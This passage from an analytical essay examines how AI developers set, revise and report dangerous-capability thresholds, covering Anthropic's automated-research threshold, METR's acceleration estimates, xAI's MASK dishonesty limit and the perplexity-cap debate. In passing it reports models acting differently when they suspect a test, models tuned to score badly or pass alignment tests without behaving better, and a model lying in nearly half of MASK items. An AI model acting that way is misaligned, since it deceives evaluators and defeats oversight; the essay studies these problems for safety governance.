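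Companies can reduce this drawback by giving verified researchers fuller access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations doing biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. But a scientific background does not guarantee safe use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September the company blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

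A less visible drawback is that when every new model gets the same label, the label no longer helps readers tell a small advance from a large one. When Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Opus 4 in May 2025, readers could still infer that it was different from earlier models. Giving every model the same label also leaves the company with less reason to keep investigating. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place.

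The obvious reply is that precaution is cheap once the safeguards exist. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of applying them. Precaution is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

Suppose L is 50 units. If a company first has to build the safeguards and delay its model, C might be 10, so it should act only if p is above 20%. If it has already built them, C might fall to 1, so it should act if p is above 2%. Finding out whether p is 10% or 60% would then make no difference to the decision, and months of extra testing would be wasted. This is a strong argument for keeping existing safeguards on models whose capabilities are in doubt, and for building safeguards early, as Anthropic did before Opus 4.

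The argument is weaker if the safeguards have gaps. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's biology classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so this does not mean the safeguards were useless. But if gaps or jailbreaks halved the harm that safeguards prevent, L would be 25 and the break-even chance would double, to 4% with existing safeguards and 40% with new ones. The remaining risk would also be larger, and a company might need to take other measures to reduce it.

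The reply also doesn't cover safeguards that a company has not built. Precaution at CB-1 costs Anthropic relatively little now, but a higher threshold might require protection against the intelligence services of major states, which would be slow and expensive to provide. At such a threshold, p matters a great deal, and a company has the strongest incentive to demand proof of danger before it acts. Outsiders should therefore examine the burden of proof most closely at thresholds where a crossing would require new safeguards.

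*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines but adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks in making a weapon, to make warnings informative again. It points out that Anthropic added safeguards for Mythos 5 in response to both CB-1 and CB-2, even though Anthropic found the model had crossed only CB-1. Companies are therefore already making important decisions in the gray area below a threshold.

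A model might reach one level if it lets generalists match specialists at design, and a higher level if it also produces plans that experts consider feasible. On the evidence above, Mythos 5.1 might have reached the lower level, at least for the crop exercise, and Mythos 5.2 would not have reached the higher one. Companies would have to define the levels before testing, or they would face the same argument about the burden of proof at every level. But readers would at least learn something by comparing one model's level with the next model's.

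## The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, unlike its two biology thresholds. The company would cross it, for example, by improving AI twice as fast as before because AI was doing much of the research. There is still a dispute over whether the threshold has been crossed. On 5 November 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed it by mid-July. Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its newest model had not met the threshold, but told investors on 10 November that the company had met it.

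A threshold is ambiguous if careful people can apply it to the same situation and reach different verdicts. Sometimes the wording is unclear, so one person takes "twice as fast" to describe the models and another takes it to describe the researchers. Sometimes everyone agrees on the meaning, but nobody can measure the quantity precisely enough. And sometimes people disagree about what evidence counts, such as whether a forecast can show that a company has crossed the threshold. Better drafting can fix unclear wording, and better data can make a measurement more precise, but resolving a disagreement about evidence requires people to agree on what they will accept, which is easier before the results are in.

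### Two ways to cross

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out the current threshold. The company would cross it by building models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five).

"Dramatic acceleration" would also cross the threshold. To meet this condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

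Anthropic explains "double the rate" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these gains are worth a ninefold increase in computing power:

3 × 3 = 9.

Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one, so the gains multiply:

9 × 9 = 81.

An 18-fold gain is only about 1.3 normal years of progress (log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3), though a reader could easily have doubled nine and guessed 18.

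Anthropic adds that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the difference is so large. Researchers mainly improve the methods, while growth in computing power depends on buying and installing chips. To get from nine to 81 while computing power still only triples, the methods have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three normal years of improvement. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster does not speed up their discoveries by the same amount. In the simple model Cotra uses, labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the pace of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Applied to Anthropic's example, the model gives these results:

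| Researchers' speed | Yearly gain from better methods | Total yearly gain | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 |
| 2 times | 4.7-fold | 14-fold | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2 |

A company that doubled its researchers' productivity would therefore be far from the threshold. Cotra thinks the requirement is now closer to a tenfold increase, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The exact figures depend on a crude model, but the general point holds as long as progress requires more than researchers' labor.

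### Five versions in 21 months

Anthropic had no threshold for automated research in its 2023 policy. It has since written five versions:

| In force from | What would cross the threshold | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Progress might outrun Anthropic's ability to assess new risks |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling | To clarify which abilities needed safeguards beyond the existing ones |
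| February 2026 | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Part of a complete rewrite of the policy |
| April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole | Readers could take the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | The current version, described above | To settle whether AI that only offsets a slowdown would count |

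The February rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic admitted that its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 under the entry-level threshold was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic had anticipated this difficulty when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, and promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, so that its case for safety would not rest on the threshold verdict alone. The current policy has no threshold for entry-level research, but it requires Anthropic to answer a question about the pace of progress, which has also proved hard.

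The April and July revisions changed the threshold's wording. Anthropic described the April revision as a clarification, though it acknowledged in the policy's changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes". The July revision addressed a harder question, whether AI meets the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. Suppose good ideas are running out, and progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate. If AI keeps progress at the old rate, Anthropic is moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and steady progress might continue at the same pace. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it was hard to define in a way the company could check.

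These revisions were reasonable and cleared up misunderstandings. But a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic is closer to its threshold than it was a year ago has to compare statements about different thresholds.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

The August risk report, which covered models as of 15 July, was the first serious test of the July wording. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company was less confident in this rating because models had become too good for its best task-based tests to be informative.

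Because those tests were of little use, Anthropic relied more on signs of how fast its research was moving. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public statement that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

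METR read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

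METR was right about this. Anthropic's phrase "less than a factor of 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, and only 1.97 is close to the threshold. The public had no way to tell which Anthropic meant.

METR's reviewers found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what they called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

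The two organizations therefore agreed more than their published statements suggested. Researchers at both thought the threshold might have been crossed but probably had not been. Anthropic publicly expressed that view as "less than a factor of 2", and METR expressed it as "plausible that they had crossed". Those phrases alone suggest a disagreement about the facts, but the two organizations mostly disagreed about how to describe a borderline case.

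### What METR could measure

METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team also saw training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not use those models itself.

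Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. After October 2025, this score rose at about 1.9 times its earlier rate.

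The result depends heavily on how someone does the analysis:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index with other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

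The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also thought that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so nobody could settle the matter by picking the analysis that fits best.

Adding unreleased models made the acceleration clearer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with the Mythos generation, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend. Including them also helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Outsiders who could see only released models had weaker evidence of acceleration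 and could have reached the wrong conclusion even if their analysis was sound.

The choice of baseline is just as important. Anthropic's threshold requires progress at twice the *fastest* rate it sustained before AI helped much. Brinsa notes that the company had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20% faster than METR's baseline, a twofold speed-up by METR's measure would be only about 1.7-fold by the policy's.

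It is also unclear whose progress counts. The February wording described AI progress between 2018 and 2024, which seems to mean the whole field. In the July version, Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest rate "we've observed", which could mean at Anthropic or anywhere. METR's analysis gives 1.9 for Anthropic's own models and 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Both are below two, but only the first is close enough that a small change in method could push it over.

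### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic would not cross the threshold if it had doubled its pace only by hiring more people or buying more chips. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. That figure was a tentative, subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

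Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read METR's figures as implying that AI alone had sped up progress by 1.7 times. One way to get that result is to give AI 80% of the doubling on a multiplicative scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

The other factors would then have raised the pace by about 1.15 times, since 1.15 × 1.74 ≈ 2.

By these figures, Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate but only 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, and the July revision leaves unclear whether that is enough. Anthropic wrote that progress must be double *both* rates, so on a strict reading it has not crossed the threshold. Another reader could argue that it has, because the next condition requires only that AI plausibly account for a "substantial" part of the doubling, and 80% is surely substantial. The strict reading also makes that condition almost pointless, because if progress were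 double what it would be without AI, AI would already account for the whole doubling.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see its redacted parts, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's summary of the rule compares current progress only with the fastest earlier rate. This is a sensible reading of what Anthropic intended, but someone who gave the rule's other comparison equal weight could accept all of METR's central estimates and conclude that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

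### Evidence that people count differently

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much faster the company's best internal model made them, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra found that it fitted surprisingly well with the roughly tenfold speed-up that the simple model would now require.

That agreement is weak evidence, because earlier estimates of the same kind had problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. It interpreted the claim to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, and judged that very unlikely. An employee could honestly report being four times as fast while thinking only of the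 tasks they give to Claude.

Counts of lines of code have a similar weakness, because people can write much more code without getting much closer to a better model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in its comparison period, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

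Benchmarks avoid these problems, but they mostly measure tasks with clear answers. The threshold refers to AI capabilities as a whole, and faster progress on gradable problems may not carry over to open-ended work such as choosing a research direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. As direct measurement becomes both harder and more important, it is tempting to rely on indirect signs of progress.

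METR based its overall judgment partly on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had access to that evidence but were still very unsure how to combine it, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would therefore not have ended the dispute, though it would have let more people take part. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

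### A threshold that the company met and its model did not

Zinner compared the statements about the threshold in three versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it disclosed that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had determined that the threshold had been met.

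Anthropic said it based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, still concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Both statements can be true. Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. Rate of progress describes the company rather than a single model, and since July the policy has let Anthropic count acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

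Counting expected acceleration toward the threshold is a good idea for this kind of danger. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is months old, and models may already be helping to build their successors. If Anthropic waited for proof, it could introduce its safeguards after the acceleration they were meant for.

The verdict is much harder to check because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. Outsiders can argue about whether the index rose 1.4 or 1.9 times as fast, but they can say almost nothing about a forecast that Anthropic has not published.

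The distinction between a company and a model also affects Anthropic's obligations. Its policy requires external review of a heavily redacted risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, the requirement may not apply yet. The same definition determines when Anthropic would have to delay development if it were clearly ahead of its competitors. Zinner quotes the company as still "evaluating the implications". METR reviewed the August report anyway, so the gap has done little harm so far, but Anthropic should say whether its determination makes any model "highly capable".

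### Would a sharper number have settled it?

Anthropic could have specified the whole test in advance by naming the index, fixing March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, including internal models and requiring the index to rise twice as fast in the main analysis. With METR's result of 1.9, the verdict would then have been a clear "not crossed".

This would have ended some of the arguments about wording, such as whose progress counts and which earlier period to use, and prevented anyone from choosing the most convenient analysis after seeing the results. But the verdict would have been more informative about the index than about the danger. The interval around 1.9 includes two, and an equally defensible assumption about task difficulty might have given 2.5. With data this noisy, two careful analysts could have agreed on the verdict and still disagreed about whether AI progress had doubled.

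The other way to cross the threshold, by fully substituting for a research staff, has been disputed much less, although it has no precise test. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were not enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, but METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2. People can agree that a model cannot replace a whole research staff because current models still seem well short of it. If a model came close, they would probably argue about what "fully substitute" means.

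A lower threshold might have been more useful than a more exact one. METR's interval in its main analysis starts at 1.5, so it would have been easier to argue that a warning level set there had been crossed, although some of the other analyses fall below it. Anthropic could have required modest safeguards at that level and stronger ones at a doubling. It notes in the July policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible, but it has not set any.

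### Would prose alone have exposed the disagreement?

Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold was a poor basis for a verdict, but it made the company's disagreement with METR visible. METR agreed that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster and that the risk was low. If Anthropic had written only that in August and had never set a number, METR could still have criticized its reasoning, but would have had no threshold to compare with 1.97. Outsiders would have had little reason to suspect that the company was near a point it had once considered important.

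The most informative sentence in the record is in the private report, where Anthropic wrote that the speed-up plausibly exceeded two. It gives readers the threshold, the company's position relative to it and the company's doubt, though a probability would have been clearer. Anthropic could have published the sentence in August without revealing anything about how it trains its models. After METR's assessment came out in November, Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, similarly wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", as quoted by Brinsa.

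## How each reporting style can be gamed

Anthropic's public phrase "less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but it obscured how close the company was to its threshold. A company can game a report without intending to mislead anyone. If staff keep choosing whichever reasonable option lets a release go ahead, the company can end up meeting the letter of every rule without providing the safety the rules were meant to ensure.

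A model can also fall below a threshold without any gaming. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations of training compute to identify frontier models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic disclosed this itself, and since June it has asked for the outdated threshold to be lowered to 10^25. A company would be gaming the threshold if it kept quiet and planned each training run to finish just below 10^26.

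One report rarely reveals whether an error was honest or an attempt at gaming. Over several reports, however, honest errors should sometimes make a model look more dangerous and sometimes less. The shortfalls that Anthropic admitted in October 2024 were similarly mixed. The missing elicitation techniques would have made its model look weaker, but Anthropic also missed its deadline by three days and used that time to improve elicitation, and it thought its replacement tasks were a stronger test than the ones in the policy.

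### Who does the gaming

A company can game a pass/fail threshold by rewording it or raising the trigger score when a model gets close. It can also tune the model to score badly on the test, for instance by training it to refuse similar questions while keeping the knowledge. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, so refusing doesn't lower the score. Finally, a company can test too weakly to reveal the model's full ability.

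Developers can tune a model to a test without planning to. In a risk report, Anthropic considered whether its training might have taught models to do well on its alignment tests without making them better behaved, and largely dismissed the worry. thezvi was less sure, because people tend to manage what they know they will measure. Claude's review for the same report raised a similar concern.

The model itself may behave differently when it suspects a test, and then even an honest company will publish a misleading result.

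Someone writing a narrative judgment can game it by selecting the evidence that supports the rating, softening a finding until it no longer alarms anyone, or redacting the part that would let readers object. Each of these also has an innocent explanation, since no report can include everything and some details would help attackers or competitors.

### Corrected definitions and moved lines

Suppose a company's policy is to add safeguards if a model solves at least 20 of 40 tasks. The company raises the threshold to 22, and its next model solves 21. It may have raised the threshold because it found two broken tasks, or because it wanted to avoid the safeguards. An outsider could better judge which by knowing whether the company announced the change before it had the result, whether it gave reasons that others can check, and whether it also reported the result under the old threshold. The last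 is the easiest to provide and the most informative, because a single sentence can tell readers that the model would have required safeguards before the change.

Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026. thezvi reads the new version as covering only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise, not other ways it could help. A model that greatly sped up the work of a team that already had experts might therefore not meet the threshold. That matters because time saved is the measure that nearly doubled between Anthropic's September and November exercises.

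The timing of the change looks acceptable, but not clearly so. Anthropic made it before publishing its verdict on Mythos 5 in June, but companies test models during training, so it may already have had some idea of the results. The explanation for the change is weaker. On its policy page, Anthropic gives only one clause, "to better track the threat model of concern", which would fit almost any rewording. Its April note on the automated-research threshold, on the same page, was much fuller. There, Anthropic quoted the old phrase and said which reading it meant.

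Anthropic provides a redline, a copy of the policy with the changes marked, so anyone can compare the old and new wording of the biology threshold. But a redline cannot show whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic could have settled whether the change affected the verdict by adding a sentence on this to the June system card.

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5's advanced biology abilities, which is some evidence that it did not game the threshold. If the company reworded the threshold to avoid safeguards, it gave up much of the benefit by imposing these restrictions anyway.

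An earlier change looks more suspicious. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its AI Safety Level 3 security standard and called the revision minor. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the company had to defend against. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that the company had met the standard. It had relaxed a requirement days before it had to comply with it, though the amendment may have been sensible, since stopping a skilled insider is very hard.

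In August 2026, thezvi predicted that companies would continue to modify thresholds, or find some other way to ignore them, when a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless. He also expects companies to act as though a model has crossed a threshold if it is obviously risky but technically below the line. The restrictions on Mythos 5 fit the second prediction well.

The reply is that bad thresholds should be fixed. Anthropic's first trigger for self-copying turned out to be set at the wrong level of ability, and keeping it would have meant expensive safeguards for little benefit. thezvi largely accepts this, because nobody would write strict rules if they could never loosen them. He wants a much higher bar for loosening them, especially when a release is pending, and thinks companies should sometimes honor a threshold they have come to regard as silly, even when doing so hurts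 them. That seems right for changes made under pressure. Between releases, a company has less to gain from loosening a rule, so readers have less reason to be suspicious of the change.

Companies have sometimes issued inconvenient verdicts. OpenAI declared Astra Critical, and Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, although it could have reworded the threshold again. Neither case directly tests thezvi's prediction, because neither crossing seemed harmless.

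### Scores just under xAI's limit

A company can also set a threshold that is easy to meet, so that it doesn't have to move it later. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI set two numeric limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and have a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when pressured to lie.

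xAI's model card for Grok 4, published the same month, reported a dishonesty rate of 43%. By November 2025, its card for Grok 4.1 reported 49% with reasoning switched on and 46% without. All three scores were under the limit, and the newer model was closer to it than the older one.

xAI could have produced this pattern by adjusting Grok 4.1 until it passed, or by releasing the model as planned and getting lucky. Three scores from two models are too few to show a cluster, and the two from Grok 4.1 are not independent. A company tuning hard to this test would probably have aimed for a more flattering score than 49%.

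The margin is also too small to mean much. MASK has 1,000 public questions. If a model's true dishonesty rate were 51%, over the limit, it would still score below 50% on a random set of that size about 26% of the time. A company that tried three such versions, with independent results, would have about a 60% chance that at least one passed:

1 − 0.74^3 ≈ 0.60.

A company could test several versions of a model and accurately report the score of only one. To rule this out, readers would need to know how many versions the company tested and what the others scored.

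Where xAI set the limit is a bigger problem than how close its models came to it. Grok 4 was already on the market when xAI published the framework, so the limit could not have stopped its release. xAI also presented the MASK limit as protection against loss of control, but a model that lies in 49% of these tests would meet it, and people can hardly trust such a model to report its own behavior. xAI could therefore meet the limit without any tuning and still show very little about safety.

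### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about which measure would be hardest to game. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The underlying quantity, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is

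L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i),

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Better predictors have lower losses.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main proposal, under which developers would commit not to go below an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be.

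OpenAI was already close to that range. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's losses had been falling by roughly 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than in the years before. At that rate, the company would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. A limit there would constrain OpenAI almost immediately, and companies have the most reason to game a limit when it starts to constrain them.

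Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool but citing three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to 机器之心, one is that a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It can change how it winds down the learning rate at the end of training, train partly on a different objective, or leave the test text in a format that the model has rarely seen. These changes need not hurt the finished model, and customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss.

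Kaplan contrasted this with a capability index such as Epoch's, which measures a model after all training is finished. To look weaker on such an index, a company must either make its product worse or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

Companies can also stay within a loss limit by making progress elsewhere. Kaplan's figures for older OpenAI models illustrate this, with a hypothetical limit that bars any loss below 0.89:

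| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

The pretraining limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Most of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan warned that such a limit would push companies towards small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, and that they might even slip ordinary text prediction into that later stage. Anthropic has preliminary evidence that such models would be less safe. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests, although the best-behaved model was also the most aware of being tested.

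Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how large this gap could be. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure it would hold, particularly once companies had put all their effort into the improvements the cap still allowed.

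A company could also change its reported loss by changing how it splits text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 12, its loss per token is 0.75 when the passage is split into 16 tokens and 1.0 when it is split into 12, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token directly would put Anthropic's models much nearer to any shared limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would close this loophole but not the others.

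Mowshowitz (2026) made two of these objections before Kaplan did. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* argues that perplexity leaves out everything after pretraining and that scores are hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz still wanted every leading developer to publish its figures, because the trend within one company's models is informative.

Kaplan is right that loss is easy to distort, but he overstates how well the capability index resists gaming. A company can sell a strong product and still report a low index score by testing it with poor prompts or few tools. Anthropic's own chart shows how much room there is, since it compares Claude models in their best internal setup with OpenAI models in their public one. There is also no commercial penalty for understating a model that the company never sells, and both companies now keep their strongest models in-house.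 For those models, protection against gaming would have to come from outsiders with enough access to run the tests themselves. Kaplan proposes such evaluators, and both companies have committed to hosting them. He would also keep loss as an early warning and track several other measures alongside it. That would help, because a company would have to explain why its loss stayed flat while its index rose.

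### What English hospitals did with targets

The best evidence of how organizations respond to numeric targets comes from outside AI. In the early 2000s, the English government rated hospital and ambulance trusts from zero to three stars, largely on whether they met a few key targets. Managers of failing trusts could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

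The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments was 23% in 2002. By the spring of 2004, after the government had set a four-hour target, it had fallen to 5.3%.

Some of the methods hospitals used to meet targets had little to do with better care. Patients waited in ambulances outside a hospital until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of letting them in. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

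Ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times to get under the limit. At some services, the number of responses spiked just before eight minutes and dropped steeply just after. The services also disagreed about which calls were urgent. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in the top category and others more than 50%, so the same target covered very different sets of patients.

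Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the overall improvement was real. Some of it probably was, since it would be difficult to hide so many waiting patients. The targets therefore seem to have produced both better care and gaming, and companies' ability to game thresholds is not enough reason to abandon them.

AI companies would be harder to catch gaming their results. An ambulance service answers thousands of calls, so a spike in response times just under the target stands out, while an AI company publishes only a handful of scores for each model. The hospitals also had inspectors and a target set by someone else. An AI company usually chooses its own test, threshold and definition of the danger, which is like letting each ambulance service decide what counts as urgent. Bevan and Hood suggested making the measurements less predictable. For AI, outside testers could keep some questions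 secret and change them for each model.

### Gamed prose

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues (2010) examined 72 reports of clinical trials whose main result was not statistically significant. In 42 of them (58%), the conclusion of the abstract contained "spin", such as drawing attention to a more favorable secondary result. The papers were peer-reviewed and usually gave the accurate figures further on. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI risk reports.

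Boutron and colleagues could count the spin because each trial had a main outcome that readers could identify and compare with the conclusion. A narrative risk report usually has no main outcome. If its authors emphasize the reassuring laboratory trial over the alarming question set, they may honestly believe the trial matters more. An author who changes the weight of a finding may leave no trace, whereas anyone can compare a raised trigger score with the original.

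Omission is even harder to detect. thezvi found Anthropic's August report somewhat reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He had reason to presume this because Anthropic had volunteered several embarrassing facts, including that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. But an author hiding something worse could also disclose lesser problems to gain readers' trust, and readers could not tell that report from an honest one.

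He also noticed that Anthropic several times conceded a version of his objections and then left its conclusions unchanged. If a report includes an admission that models may recognize tests, for example, readers can at least check whether that admission lowers the stated confidence in the results. If it doesn't, the admission has made the report look more candid without affecting the rating.

Redactions are easier to see than omissions. METR compared the private and public versions and showed how much redactions can matter, but it could compare only what Anthropic had written down. To find tests left out of both versions, a reviewer would need a list of every test the company had started. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for this reason, and an AI company could similarly give an outside body a dated list of its planned tests, including the one or two results it expected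 to matter most.

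## How each reporting style can give false reassurance

A company can test honestly, report everything it found and still leave readers too confident. The reassurance is false even if the model turns out to be harmless, because a bad test that happens to be right this time will mislead people who rely on it later.

### What a pass is worth

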